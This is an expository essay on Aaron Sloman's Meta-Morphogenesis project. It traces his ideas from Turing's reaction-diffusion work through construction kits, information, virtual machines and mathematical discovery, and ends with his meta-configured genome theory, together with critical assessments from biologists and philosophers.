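# Aaron Sloman's Meta-Morphogenesis project on the evolution of information processing

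## How the project began and what "meta-morphogenesis" means

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, founded the Meta-Morphogenesis project in late 2011 to try to explain how a lifeless planet came to have minds. He approaches the question through information processing, asking how living things came to acquire, store, combine and use information, first in simple chemical control and much later in thought. The project's name adapts the term "morphogenesis" from a 1952 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing on how embryos get their shape.

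Sloman started out in mathematics. As Sloman (2020) recounts in *Varieties Of Evolved Forms Of Consciousness, Including Mathematical Consciousness*, the philosophers he met around 1959 seemed to him to ignore what it is like to find a proof in geometry, so he switched to philosophy and in 1962 finished a thesis defending Immanuel Kant's account of mathematical knowledge. He came across AI in 1969 and learned to program, hoping to build a robot that could reason about space. That proved very difficult, and the difficulty is part of the background to the Meta-Morphogenesis project. In *Gaps Between Human and Artificial Mathematics*, Sloman names the poor understanding of mathematical thinking as one of the project's motives.

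### Turing on chemistry

"Morphogenesis" means the development of an organism's physical form. In "The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis" (1952), Turing asked how chemistry alone could produce that form from a fertilised egg, which has little visible structure. He imagined a tissue containing two chemicals that react with each other and diffuse from cell to cell. Biologists later called them the activator and the inhibitor. The activator promotes the production of both chemicals, and the inhibitor holds the activator back.

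Suppose an activator and an inhibitor are in balance throughout a tissue, and a chance fluctuation raises the activator at one spot. The activator then produces more of itself and more inhibitor there. If the inhibitor spreads faster than the activator, much of it leaves the spot and suppresses the activator in the surrounding cells. The spot keeps growing, and another can start further away, where the inhibitor has thinned out. Reaction and diffusion alone have turned a uniform tissue into a spotted or striped one. The commentary *Do Turing Patterns Provide a Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis?* gives the mechanism's modern name, diffusion-driven instability.

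The name records a surprise, because diffusion normally smooths things out. With *u* for the concentration of the activator and *v* for that of the inhibitor, the equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=f(u,v)+D_u\nabla^2u,\qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t}=g(u,v)+D_v\nabla^2v$$

where *f* and *g* are the net rates at which the reactions produce each chemical and the two *D*s measure how fast each one spreads. Near the balance point, let *a* be the strength with which the activator promotes itself and *d* the strength with which the inhibitor damps itself. Without diffusion the balance is stable only if *a* is smaller than *d*. For diffusion to upset it, *a* times *D_v* has to exceed *d* times *D_u*. Both can hold only if *D_v* is larger than *D_u*, which is why the inhibitor must be the faster of the two.

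Researchers looking for Turing's patterns in real embryos have had setbacks, but rather little in Sloman's project depends on their success. Sloman took from Turing's paper a style of explanation in which many small interactions add up to a large structure of a new kind. He also went further than Turing by treating chemistry as the first medium in which organisms processed information. *Alan Turing's Legacy* (2012), a paper that treats natural processes in general as computation, acknowledges that Turing never claimed that his chemicals computed anything.

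He finds a hint of this in Turing's better-known 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which introduced the imitation game. Turing wrote, "In the nervous system chemical phenomena are at least as important as electrical." Sloman wondered why Turing had turned to the chemistry of embryos so soon after writing about thinking machines. He took this neglected sentence as a clue, and says that thinking about it triggered the project.

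Turing's remark about chemistry comes from a passage on the Analytical Engine, the purely mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century. Turing argues there that people make too much of the fact that brains and modern computers both use electricity, since Babbage's machine would have used none and could in principle have done the same computations. The remark supports his view that the physical medium is not what matters. Sloman suspects nearly the opposite, that chemistry may give brains abilities that digital computers lack. Turing may have come to think so too by 1952, but the 1950 passage is not evidence that he did.

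### The forgotten slot

The project began with an editorial accident. In 2011 Barry Cooper invited Sloman to contribute to *Alan Turing: His Work and Impact*, a large edition of Turing's papers that Cooper was preparing, with commentaries by later writers. Cooper chaired the Turing Centenary Committee, according to the front matter of Cooper and Hodges's *The Once and Future Turing*. The plan then changed, and Sloman wrote chapters for Part I and Part III, which left a forgotten slot in Part IV, on morphogenesis. To fill it, Sloman asked himself what Turing, who died in 1954 at 41, would have done with another 30 or 40 years.

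Two of the earlier chapters, parts 1 and 2 of "Virtual Machinery and Evolution of Mind", develop ideas from Sloman's *Evolution* (2011), which defends Darwin against critics who accepted that natural selection could produce bodies but denied that it could produce minds. Sloman's reply uses the idea of a virtual machine, a working system such as a running program, which exists only in physical hardware but can't be described using only the concepts of physics. A chess program, for example, can detect and respond to a threat to its queen, but queens and threats don't appear in a list of the hardware's voltages. People don't find this mysterious, because engineers built the program. Sloman argues that if evolution also produced virtual machinery, mental states could be real, have effects and have evolved. The comparison removes an objection in principle but leaves open which virtual machines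 evolved and when, which is roughly where the later project starts.

In "The Mythical Turing Test", his other contribution to Part III, Sloman argues that Turing never offered the imitation game as a test of intelligence. According to Sloman, Turing predicted how well machines would play the game by the year 2000, and used the prediction to introduce his answers to objections to the idea of thinking machines. Sloman also thinks the search for a single test is a mistake, and would rather people studied the many different designs that minds can have.

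The chapter for Part IV, "Meta-Morphogenesis: Evolution of Information-Processing Machinery", is the founding document. Sloman summarized its main idea in the abstract of *Meta-Morphogenesis*, a talk in Cambridge on 8 May 2012. Turing had worked on how a single organism changes between egg and adult, and Sloman proposed to look across generations at three things that keep altering one another: the environment, the bodies of animals, and the information-processing abilities that earlier evolution has already produced. Their interaction produces increasingly complex forms of what he calls informed control.

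At first an organism uses information only to control its physical behaviour, as a house-fly does when it escapes a swatter. Later, some organisms also control their own information processing. Sloman's later article illustrates this with an animal that has to keep information it may never need. The animal is building a shelter and cannot tell whether the winter will be cold, so it spends its time collecting food but stores the locations of insulating material, and fetches the material only if the temperature drops.

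Sloman thought this second kind of control might explain qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He thought it might also explain what the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith called representational redescription, in which a learner reorganises piecemeal knowledge into a form from which new conclusions follow. He called the theory "rudimentary", which is fair. He described something to be explained and suggested where to look, but he had no counterpart to the equations from which Turing's paper derives patterns.

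The project also began with a guess about what Turing would have worked on had he lived longer. Sloman has no direct evidence that Turing was thinking along these lines, and in the 2020 article he still writes of what he suspects Turing suspected. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer and a mathematical physicist, considered the same question in his essay "What Would Alan Turing Have Done After 1954?" and pointed instead to Turing's late interest in quantum mechanics. Sloman and Hodges each imagine Turing moving towards their own field. The project could still be valuable even if Turing would never have asked its research question.

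The book came out in 2013. By then Sloman had been speaking about the chapter's ideas for a year, in Cambridge and, on 10 December 2012, at a Future of Humanity Institute conference in Oxford.

### Changes to the mechanisms of change

Sloman uses "meta-morphogenesis" to mean any process of change that alters the mechanisms of change. Evolution does this when it produces something that changes how later variants arise or what determines which of them survive. If a bird's wings get longer over many generations but mutation and selection still work as they did at the start, that is evolution but not meta-morphogenesis.

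*Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI* (2020) explains the term as the "morphogenesis of morphogenesis". This conveys that morphogenesis applies to itself, but it is too narrow if morphogenesis means the growth of physical form, because Sloman is mostly interested in changes in how organisms learn, choose and reason.

Sexual reproduction is a clear case, because it changed the supply of variation. In a population that reproduces by simple copying, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals can end up in one organism only if one of them occurs again in a descendant of the other's carrier. With sex, the two carriers or their descendants can mate, and some of the offspring inherit both. The number of possible combinations grows fast. If two strains differ at ten places in the genome, and each place can be inherited independently,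 recombination can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets from the same twenty variants. Sex also lets lineages join as well as split, which Sloman gives as one reason for picturing evolution as a tangled network instead of a branching tree.

Mate choice changed the other half of the mechanism, selection. Before any animal chose its mates, predators, weather, disease, food and chance meetings determined whose genes continued. Once females of some species begin to prefer males with brighter feathers, for example, genes for bright feathers spread because of what happens in the females' nervous systems. Perception and preference, which evolution had produced, are now part of the selection process.

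In the Oxford talk, posted the next year as *Metamorphogenesis* (2013), Sloman pointed to species that delay sexual maturity until learning can influence the choice of a mate and the care of young. An animal that breeds almost at once can rely only on inherited preferences, while one that breeds after several years can also use what it has learned about its neighbours. This learning doesn't enter the genome, but it affects which genomes get copied, so a change in development has allowed learning to influence the direction of evolution.

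Biologists knew both cases well. Darwin wrote at length about mate choice in 1871, and geneticists were analysing the advantages of recombination by the 1930s. Sloman's contribution is to group them with changes that other researchers study separately. The list in his talk includes learning new ways to learn, the evolution of new types of learning, new forms of learning that support new forms of evolution, and social and cultural change. He suggests that some of these may speed up evolution.

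He also compares evolution to a blind theorem prover. The "theorems" are about what is possible, and the proof of each is the history that led to it. For example, the existence of an animal that can learn shows that such animals are possible, and its ancestry shows one way they can evolve. The comparison works well enough for claims that something is possible, but it doesn't help with claims that something is impossible, because the fact that evolution has never produced something doesn't prove that it couldn't.

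Read broadly, the definition of meta-morphogenesis covers almost every adaptation. A longer wing, for example, lets a bird reach new food and escape old predators, so it also affects which later variants survive. The term is useful only if we distinguish changes in the mechanism of evolution from changes in the conditions under which it operates. Sex and mate choice clearly change the mechanism, but many other cases will be a matter of judgement.

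### Information in Jane Austen's sense

Everything in the project depends on the word "information", and Sloman does not use it as engineers do. In the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, the quantity of interest is the entropy of a source, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as the definition of Shannon information. If a source sends message *i* with probability *pᵢ*, its entropy is

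$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of one bit. Its entropy is the same whether the lamp means that dinner is ready or that an army has landed, because entropy depends only on probabilities.

Sloman uses "information" in an older sense, in which it is about something and can therefore be useful to somebody. He calls this "Austen information", after Jane Austen, who used the word this way in her novels more than a century before Shannon. In this sense the dinner and the army are very different pieces of information, since they call for different actions. Sloman accuses some of Shannon's readers of confusion, but not Shannon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* points out that Shannon himself was cautious about the word, to which different writers had given different meanings.

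Sloman takes the use of information to mean mainly control, so he counts more than facts as information. He borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between belief-like and desire-like states. An organism needs to change a belief-like state that doesn't match the world, but it tries to change the world to match a desire-like state. A bird repairing its nest needs both a record of where the twigs are and a specification of where they should be. Sloman extends the distinction to molecules and describes genetic information as partly desire-like because it helps steer growth towards what the developing organism needs, though neither the genome nor the embryo has to be aware of this.

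Sloman does not say exactly where such information stops. Rivers and snow on mountains also respond to their surroundings, but nobody thinks they are alive, and he leaves the reasons "as an exercise for readers". He comes closest to a criterion when he says that levers and gear wheels merely pass on physical influences, whereas organisms acquire information from several sources and combine it in ways that depend on context. This describes the difference reasonably well, but it uses the word "information", which it is meant to explain. Sloman argues that sciences often begin with concepts they later have to refine, as physics did with weight and mass, and that a more advanced biology may replace "information" with a richer family of terms. For now the word marks out a field of study, and he gives no test for whether a given molecule carries information in his sense.

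### The "major transitions" of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry

Biology already had a well-known theory of large steps in evolution when Sloman wrote his chapter. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry traced the growth of biological complexity through a few changes, including the joining of genes into chromosomes, the genetic code, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, multicellular bodies, animal colonies and human language. Sloman groups their work with studies of physical form and behaviour, and presents transitions in information processing as neglected.

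This gives Maynard Smith and Szathmáry too little credit. They said that their transitions involved changes in how information is stored and transmitted, and they chose several of the cases for that reason. The genetic code and language are both changes of this kind. Their list also includes sex, the clearest example of meta-morphogenesis. In a 2000 paper on the concept of information in biology, Maynard Smith even argued that genes carry information in a sense that involves meaning, because natural selection has shaped them to have the effects they have. This sense of "information" is close to the one Jane Austen used.

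Sloman and the pair Maynard Smith and Szathmáry still differ in which information they follow. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry were mainly concerned with inheritance and with how units that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Sloman is at least as interested in what an organism does with information during its life. One question in Sloman's Oxford talk was which organisms were first able to learn about a lasting layout of food, obstacles and dangers when they could sense only a tiny part of it at a time. Some may have done so by leaving marks in the environment, others by building an internal map. An animal could acquire such a map without any change in how its genes are stored or in what counts as an individual, so this would not appear among the major transitions, but it is exactly the kind of change that belongs on Sloman's list.

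## Construction kits and the gap Sloman sees in natural selection

An animal with an internal map of its surroundings can find food that its rivals miss, so natural selection can explain why map-making spread once some animal could do it. Sloman also wants to know what made such an animal possible. In *Construction Kits for Biological Evolution* (2017), a chapter in *The Incomputable*, he argues that natural selection cannot explain this. He thinks biology needs a theory of construction kits, which are sets of parts and ways of combining them that together determine what can be built.

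### The argument

Sloman criticizes a statement by Graham Bell, an evolutionary biologist at McGill University. In the 2008 edition of *Selection: The Mechanism of Evolution*, Bell wrote that only selection can explain the complexity of living things and that no other kind of explanation is needed.

Sloman starts from the fact that selection acts on variants that already exist. In the nineteenth century, for example, dark peppered moths became common in English industrial towns because birds found the pale ones more easily on sooty trees. Selection explains why most of the moths there ended up dark, but not how a moth can be dark in the first place.

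Mutation alone does not fill this gap, because its effects depend on mechanisms the organism already has. Geneticists have traced the dark moths to a stretch of mobile DNA that inserted itself into a gene called *cortex*. The insertion could blacken a wing only because moths already had the chemistry to make dark pigment and cells that put it into scales. Sloman compares random changes in DNA to random presses of the buttons on a drinks dispenser. The presses explain why somebody got soup instead of tea, but not why the machine can make tea, which depends on what is inside it.

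He concludes that biologists need a theory of what physics and chemistry can generate, including how earlier products of evolution made later ones possible.

The premise about selection is a little too strong. In the 1990s the philosopher Karen Neander argued, against Elliott Sober, that selection also helps to explain which variants arise. Suppose an adaptation needs two particular mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in 10⁸, in a population with a million births per generation. Both will occur in the same newborn about once in ten billion generations. But if the first is useful alone and selection spreads it to the whole population, the second will join it about once in a hundred generations. Selection can therefore make a combination likely that would otherwise almost never arise. Sloman is still right that chemistry explains why those two changes make a protein work better.

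Bell could probably agree, since every explanation takes something for granted, and an explanation of why wings suit flying so well can take chemistry for granted. Sloman's argument works against the literal claim that biologists need no other category of explanation, but few biologists would defend that claim if pressed.

Artificial life research offers some evidence that the background matters. Since the 1990s, researchers have built many programs in which digital organisms copy themselves with errors and compete for space or computing time. Most of these systems soon stop producing anything qualitatively new, although mutation and selection continue. This would be expected if selection needs a rich construction kit, but small populations or simple environments could also explain it.

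### Kits, and kits that make kits

The fundamental construction kit is what physics and chemistry provided before life began. Nothing existed to put its parts together, so they had to be able to assemble themselves. Fatty molecules in water, for example, form closed membranes, and in 1985 the biochemist David Deamer showed that compounds extracted from a meteorite do this too. Something like a cell membrane could therefore have formed before there were any cells.

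Derived construction kits come from earlier kits, through evolution or other natural processes, and make it possible to build new things. One example is in the immune system of jawed vertebrates, where a developing white blood cell makes the gene for one part of an antibody by joining three pieces of DNA. Humans inherit roughly 40 usable versions of the first piece, 23 of the second and 6 of the third, which allows about 5,500 combinations. The antibody's other part and random changes at the joins multiply this number many times. As a result, a person can make antibodies against molecules that none of their ancestors encountered.

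Sloman also classifies kits by what they are made of. A concrete kit, such as Lego or plasticine, has physical parts. In organisms, the twenty amino acids that cells link into proteins are one such kit. An abstract kit, such as a grammar or a programming language, produces abstract things such as sentences or programs. The grammars of human languages are the obvious biological example, since people evolved the ability to acquire and use them.

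A hybrid kit combines the two. The honeybee's waggle dance is arguably one, because it consists of physical movements on a honeycomb whose meaning is set by rules. The angle of the bee's run gives the direction of food relative to the sun, and a longer run means the food is further away.

Sloman calls a kit that makes other kits a meta-construction kit. For example, a human embryo has no working immune system at first, but it grows the bone marrow whose cells later assemble antibody genes. When evolution produces such a kit, it changes what later evolution has to work with, and this change is a case of meta-morphogenesis.

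Building also often requires scaffolding, which supports the work but needn't remain in the finished product. For example, most of the bones in human limbs start as cartilage, which bone gradually replaces. Because scaffolding can disappear, it is hard to infer a kit from its products. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith made this point about the origin of life using a stone arch, which can't stand until it is complete, so its builders must have held the stones up with something they later removed. Early organisms may likewise have depended on molecules that no organism contains today.

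A kit determines what can be built, but not which of those things will be. A chain of 100 amino acids can have any of 20¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Evolution can have tried only a minute fraction of these chains. A theory of kits would therefore explain rather little without an account of which products evolution could reach, and that account requires selection.

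### Three strips of Meccano

Sloman illustrates how kits work with Meccano, a toy made of metal strips with evenly spaced holes, which children join with nuts and bolts. If two strips lie flat on a table, bolted together at one end loosely enough to turn, they can swing like a pair of scissors, so one angle is free to vary. Bolting a third strip to the loose end of the second adds another free angle. When the two remaining loose ends are bolted together, the strips form a triangle, and none of the angles can change any more.

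One can check this by counting. A loose strip on a table has three ways to move, since it can slide in two directions and turn. Each bolt removes two of them by keeping a point on one strip at a point on another. Moving the whole structure about doesn't change its shape, so we subtract three more. With *n* strips and *j* bolts, the number of angles free to vary independently is

$$F=3n-2j-3$$

This gives one degree of freedom for two strips and one bolt, two for three strips and two bolts, and none for three strips and three bolts. Adding a strip and a bolt added one degree of freedom, but adding the third bolt alone removed two.

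The angles are fixed because the lengths determine them. If the sides are *a*, *b* and *c*, the angle *C* opposite *c* satisfies

$$\cos C=\frac{a^2+b^2-c^2}{2ab}$$

so strips of 3, 4 and 5 units always make a right angle. The triangle will close only if each strip is shorter than the other two put together. Four strips joined in a ring still have one free angle, which is why a rectangle can lean over into a parallelogram. Plus Magazine's *Outer space* uses electricity pylons to make the same point. The triangle is the only rigid polygon that engineers can make from jointed struts, so the apparent squares in a pylon are really pairs of triangles.

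The triangle's rigidity comes from how the strips and bolts are arranged, not from a new force, a stiffer material or any single part. This constraint also makes new things possible, because a rigid triangle can hold up a load that would fold a loose chain of strips. Evolution has also produced triangular bracing. In *On Growth and Form* (1917), the biologist D'Arcy Thompson described a bone in a vulture's wing whose internal struts form a row of triangles, much like the girders of a bridge.

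The Meccano example shows how a new arrangement of parts can bring new constraints and new powers. However, a child assembles the Meccano parts, and nobody does this in evolution, so the example does not explain how parts come to be arranged that way.

### Evolution as a "blind mathematician"

Because of examples like this, Sloman calls evolution a "blind mathematician", or blind theorem prover, which proves that things are possible by producing them. When evolution produced the vulture's wing, for instance, it proved that a bone can be built like a bridge girder.

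Sloman also has in mind mathematical facts that organisms exploit without knowing them. One concerns negative feedback, in which a system responds to any change by pushing the other way. An animal that cools itself when it gets too hot and warms itself when it gets too cold will stay near one temperature, provided that its corrections are neither too late nor too strong. The same mathematics applies to salt in blood and to the speed of a steam engine, and it was true before any organism used it.

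Evolution's "proofs" are no help with impossibilities, and they don't explain anything either. A geometer's proof that no triangle of rigid strips can bend gives the reason, and other people can check it line by line. Most of the record of the vulture's ancestry is lost, and even a complete one would be full of accidents unrelated to triangles. Nor did that history involve any understanding, as Sloman admits by calling evolution blind, and understanding is a large part of what makes somebody a mathematician.

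### Virtual machines as products of kits

In his 2011 paper, Sloman used a word processor to illustrate the effects of virtual machines. Typing a letter into a full line may move a word to the next line, push another line onto the next page and eventually renumber the chapter. Repeating the edit the next day might use different transistors. Someone can write a spelling checker for the word processor without knowing any physics.

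This is why Sloman counts virtual machines among the products of abstract kits. A programming language's operations and its rules for combining them determine which programs people can write in it, just as Meccano's strips and bolts determine what people can build with it. An operating system is a virtual machine on which other virtual machines run, so it is both the product of one kit and part of another.

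Given Sloman's own distinctions, it would be more accurate to classify the kit for a running virtual machine as hybrid. He separates mathematical structures, which do nothing, from physical machines and running virtual machines, which make things happen. For example, a flight-control system might use three computers that vote on each decision. One fast computer simulating all three would be mathematically equivalent, but a single fault could make all three fail. An abstract kit provides the design of a virtual machine, but only physical machinery can run it.

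The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's objection to mental causation also applies here. If the transistors already bring about every physical effect, the spelling checker seems to have nothing left to cause. Sloman thinks of causation as a web of connections in which some events prevent, enable or ensure others. The voltages move the electrons, but the page would still have stayed the same if the checker had found no mistake. This kind of dependence is enough for engineers, but philosophers disagree about whether it is enough for real causation.

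Sloman believes that more sophisticated organisms need virtual machinery to control themselves. Engineers have shown that layers of virtual machinery make very complicated systems manageable, which is a reason to look for such layers in brains. But nobody can yet list the operations of an animal's mind the way a programmer can list those of a programming language.

### Biologists who study where variants come from

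Biologists can object that they already study the mechanisms inside the drinks dispenser. Evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", studies how development shapes the variation on which selection acts. In *The Plausibility of Life* (2005), Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart proposed a theory of "facilitated variation". They argued that animals share very old core processes, such as those by which cells signal, move and stick together, and that evolution mostly changes when, where and how strongly these processes operate. Because the processes are robust and only loosely linked, a small genetic change can produce a large and workable change in the body.

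For example, if a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the animal doesn't need further mutations to lengthen the muscles, nerves and blood vessels to match. Blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen, and nerves send out many branches and keep those that reach a target. Arhat Abzhanov, Clifford Tabin and colleagues found in 2004 that Darwin's finches with deep, broad beaks make more of a signalling protein called BMP4 in the developing beak. When they raised its level in chick embryos, the chicks grew deeper, broader beaks. Prescott and Krubitzer (2018) point out in *Evo-Devo* that a developing organism can respond flexibly to such shifts and still be viable, which is very different from the traditional picture of evolution exploring random changes in form.

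Sloman acknowledged Kirschner and Gerhart's theory in 2017, and it fills part of the gap he saw in natural selection. Their core processes amount to what he calls a derived construction kit, though they don't use the term, and they have experiments showing how parts of it work. However, they begin with cells that already have most of these processes and say much less about how chemistry made such cells possible. They also focus mainly on bodies, whereas Sloman wants to explain perception, learning and reasoning. These omissions are real, but they are unfinished work in an existing field and don't show that biologists have overlooked the whole question.

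### Whether the theory could be wrong

Sloman's theory seems hard to contradict by observation. If biologists discover a new ability in some animal, he can say that a kit made it possible, and if they never find an ability, he can say that the kits allowed it but it never evolved. By the philosopher Karl Popper's standard, a theory that no observation could contradict is not scientific.

Sloman had answered this kind of criticism in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), more than thirty years before the project began. He argued that scientists look for laws that predict what will happen, but also find out what kinds of things are possible and explain how. Atomic theory, for instance, explains how a few dozen elements can make millions of different substances, without predicting which will turn up in a given place. A single example can confirm a statement that something is possible,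 but no number of failures to find one will refute it.

Explanations of possibilities can still be criticized. An explanation may be circular, or too vague to account for the details of what is possible. It may also imply that impossible things can happen. For example, a chemical theory that allowed stable compounds of any elements in any proportions would explain how water is possible, but it would be a bad theory because it would also allow compounds that can't exist.

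Laboratory chemistry provides a good example of confirmation. *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling* (López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson, 2024) discusses experiments in which Marta Dueñas-Díez and Juan Pérez-Mercader used ordinary chemicals mixed in a single vessel, without any biochemistry, to recognise patterns in sequences of symbols. A simple reaction between two molecules recognised patterns that need only a fixed amount of memory. A network of acid-base reactions handled a harder class, of which correctly nested brackets are the standard example. An oscillating mixture, the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, handled an even harder class.

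The experiments show that chemistry without life can process sequences in these ways, which supports Sloman's view of the fundamental kit. But the chemists decided which substance stood for which symbol and what counted as a correct answer. In Sloman's sense of information, the result was useful only to the chemists, not to the mixture.

Sloman's 1978 defence works well for particular explanations, provided they specify the parts of a kit and the rules for combining them. It works less well for the general claim that some series of kits leads from physics to minds, because almost any discovery is compatible with that claim. For the general claim, Sloman appeals to the standard of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged a research programme by whether it keeps leading to new discoveries. This standard is fair, but it means that support for the general claim depends on future results.

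### Analogy and formal theory

A harder criticism to answer is that "construction kit" is an analogy taken from toys. Meccano comes with a list of parts, and it is easy to work out what a few of them will do together. Sloman has no such list for the fundamental kit and no general method for deriving a kit's products from its parts. He reasonably describes the theory as a long-term research programme, but that doesn't remove the difficulty.

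The physicist Chiara Marletto's "Constructor Theory of Life" (2015) takes a more formal approach than Sloman does. Constructor theory, which David Deutsch proposed, expresses the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible and which are impossible. A transformation is possible if no law limits how accurately something could perform it and remain able to perform it again. Marletto argued that accurate self-reproduction and natural selection are possible under laws that have no biological designs built into them, as long as those laws allow digital information to exist. She also concluded that an accurate self-reproducer must contain a recipe that it copies piece by piece, correcting errors along the way, which is roughly what cells do with DNA. Sloman and Marletto both ask what physics makes possible, but she states her assumptions precisely enough for a critic to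 find any faulty step. However, her result covers life in general and doesn't explain how evolution got from a bacterium to an animal that can plan.

López-Díaz and colleagues complain that theories describing life as information, including Marletto's, have not explained how information processing emerged from chemistry. Their model starts from the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who thought that organisms are distinctive because they make their own catalysts. They represent such a system as a simple machine with a memory. Each time a catalyst acts, the count in memory goes up by one, and after a set number of actions the machine enters a "death" state and the count returns to zero. Weaker versions of the model represent earlier stages of evolution, beginning with networks of reactions that can recognise only the simplest patterns.

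This is much closer to a strict theory of kits, because it specifies the parts and what each does. It is also very abstract, and the three researchers leave experimental tests for later. Sloman's theory covers far more of biology, from membranes to grammars, but it gives no way to calculate what a kit cannot build, except in simple cases like the Meccano triangle.

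## Mathematical discovery, the genome and the limits of computers

Anyone who bolts three Meccano strips into a triangle can feel that it won't bend. Most people can also see that no other triangle of rigid strips would bend, whatever its size. Sloman thinks this second insight is one of the hardest things his project has to explain. Ancient geometers made many discoveries of this kind, and by about 300 BC Euclid had organised them in the *Elements*. They had no modern logic or algebra, and coordinates came almost two thousand years later. So people must have had some other way of finding out what is necessary and what is impossible, and a theory of how minds evolved ought to explain it.

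### Kant's view of geometry

David Hume divided knowledge into relations between ideas, which thought alone can establish, and matters of fact, which need experience. He put geometry in the first group. In 1781 Kant argued that Hume's scheme was too simple because it treated three distinctions as one. Knowledge is empirical if it rests on experience. A truth is analytic if it follows from definitions and logic alone, and synthetic if it does not. It is necessary if it could not have been false, and contingent if it could have been.

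Kant held that the truths of geometry are non-empirical, synthetic and necessary. One of his examples was that two straight lines cannot enclose a space. We can learn from experience only that no two lines have done so yet, and the definitions of "two" and "straight" include nothing about enclosing a space.

On a globe, however, the straightest paths are great circles, and two meridians enclose a space between the poles. Nineteenth-century mathematicians developed consistent geometries that differ from Euclid's, and Einstein used one in his theory of gravity. Philosophers such as Carl Hempel concluded that Kant was wrong. Sloman replies that Einstein refuted a theory about physical space, but not ancient discoveries about Euclidean spaces, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

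This reply keeps the necessity but makes it harder to say that geometry is synthetic. In a passage that appears in *Axiomatic Method and Category Theory* (2012), Bertrand Russell wrote that pure mathematics is not concerned with whether Euclid's axioms hold of actual space. On this view, geometers claim only that the theorems follow from the axioms, and David Hilbert showed in 1899 that logic is enough to derive them. Sloman answers with an objection from the logician Gottlob Frege. Hilbert's "points" and "lines" can be anything that obeys his axioms, whereas Euclid was writing about spatial structures, and his axioms were discoveries about them.

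Philosophers still disagree about this, but the project relies only on the historical fact that the Greeks did not find their theorems using Hilbert's logic, even if that logic can reproduce all of Euclid.

### A stretching triangle

Sloman (2018), in *Can Digital Computers Support Ancient Mathematical Consciousness?*, gives an example that needs no training. A line through the vertex *A* of a triangle *ABC* crosses the side *BC* at a point *D* between *B* and *C*. What happens to the angle at *A* as *A* moves along this line, away from *BC*?

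Sloman put the question informally to at least 40 people, most of them not mathematicians. He reports that they all worked out that the angle gets smaller, though many could not say why it must.

Euclid's methods provide a proof. Call the new, more distant position *A′*. In the triangle *A′AB*, the angle *BAD* is an exterior angle, and Euclid had proved that an exterior angle is larger than either of the opposite interior angles. So *BAD* is larger than *BA′D*. For the same reason *CAD* is larger than *CA′D*, and adding the two sides gives

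$$\angle BAC=\angle BAD+\angle CAD>\angle BA'D+\angle CA'D=\angle BA'C$$

A programmer might use trigonometry instead. If *A* moves straight up from the midpoint of *BC*, its angle is 2 arctan(*w*/*h*), where *w* is half the length of *BC* and *h* is the height. Doubling the height from *w* to 2*w* reduces the angle from 90° to about 53°. Sloman's respondents saw without a formula that one continuous quantity decreases as another increases, for triangles of every shape and size.

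Intuition helps less if the line meets the extension of *BC* outside the triangle. The angle then grows before it shrinks. For example, if the crossing point is 1 unit from *B* and 4 units from *C*, the angle is largest when *A* is 2 units from it.

The word "must" also depends on the surface being flat, an assumption that people don't notice. If *B* and *C* are on the equator of a globe, a quarter of the way round from each other, and *A* moves north from the point midway between them, the angle at *A* falls from almost 180° to 90° at the pole. It grows again as *A* continues down the other side. Sloman accepts that truths of this kind need not hold on every surface. His respondents got the right answer for a flat surface by picturing it, but without realising that flatness mattered. A written proof makes such assumptions easier to find.

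### Probability and impossibility

Sloman uses such examples to argue that learning from statistics cannot explain geometry. A neural network could measure thousands of triangles and find that their angles always add up to about 180°, but this would not rule out an exception in the next triangle.

He adds, correctly, that impossibility is not just a very low probability. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability that its tip hits any particular point is zero, but it will hit some point. The difference also matters in practice, because an animal that recognises that a branch can't fit through a gap need not try it at every angle.

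Sloman goes further and says that trainable neural networks "cannot even express" the idea that something is impossible. This doesn't follow, because the strengths of a network's connections are different from what the network represents. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of simplified neurons can carry out logical operations, including negation. Brains also contain cells whose connections vary in strength, and they can represent impossibility. The weaker claim that a record of frequencies is not a proof, however long it is, still holds.

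### The meta-configured genome

The first geometers had no geometry teachers, so culture alone cannot explain their ability. But many societies never developed explicit geometry, so the genome can't simply contain it. Sloman and Jackie Chappell, a biologist at Birmingham, developed a theory to explain the ability.

A chick can walk and peck soon after hatching, while a young crow or human is helpless at first but becomes far more versatile. Starting from this contrast, Chappell and Sloman proposed in *Natural and Artificial Meta-Configured Altricial Information-Processing Systems* (2007) that evolution had produced "a kind of architecture that grows itself". In their terms, genes provide meta-competences, which are abilities to acquire further abilities, often through play and exploration. This learning can make sudden jumps, as when an animal that dealt only with patterns in its own sensations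 and movements might start to represent objects in the world.

By 2020 Sloman was describing a "meta-configured genome", whose genes take effect in staggered waves. Genes expressed early build the body, simple behaviours and motives to explore. An opportunity can trigger one of these motives without any reward being involved, and the animal picks up information that may be useful later. Genes expressed later supply general patterns, and what the individual has already learned fills the gaps in them. The resulting abilities lead to new exploration, which provides material for the next wave. Programmers do something similar when they write one sorting procedure that can put names in alphabetical order or dates in chronological order, depending on the rule they give it.

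In language, a child first acquires a stock of sounds or signs, then of phrases that work. Later a more general pattern develops, and the stored phrases determine which grammar it becomes. A child who used to say "went" may then start saying "goed", applying a rule instead of recalling the word. A further stage deals with exceptions. In this way, almost the same genome can produce thousands of languages. Because children learn from what earlier generations invented, they can develop abilities that none of their ancestors had.

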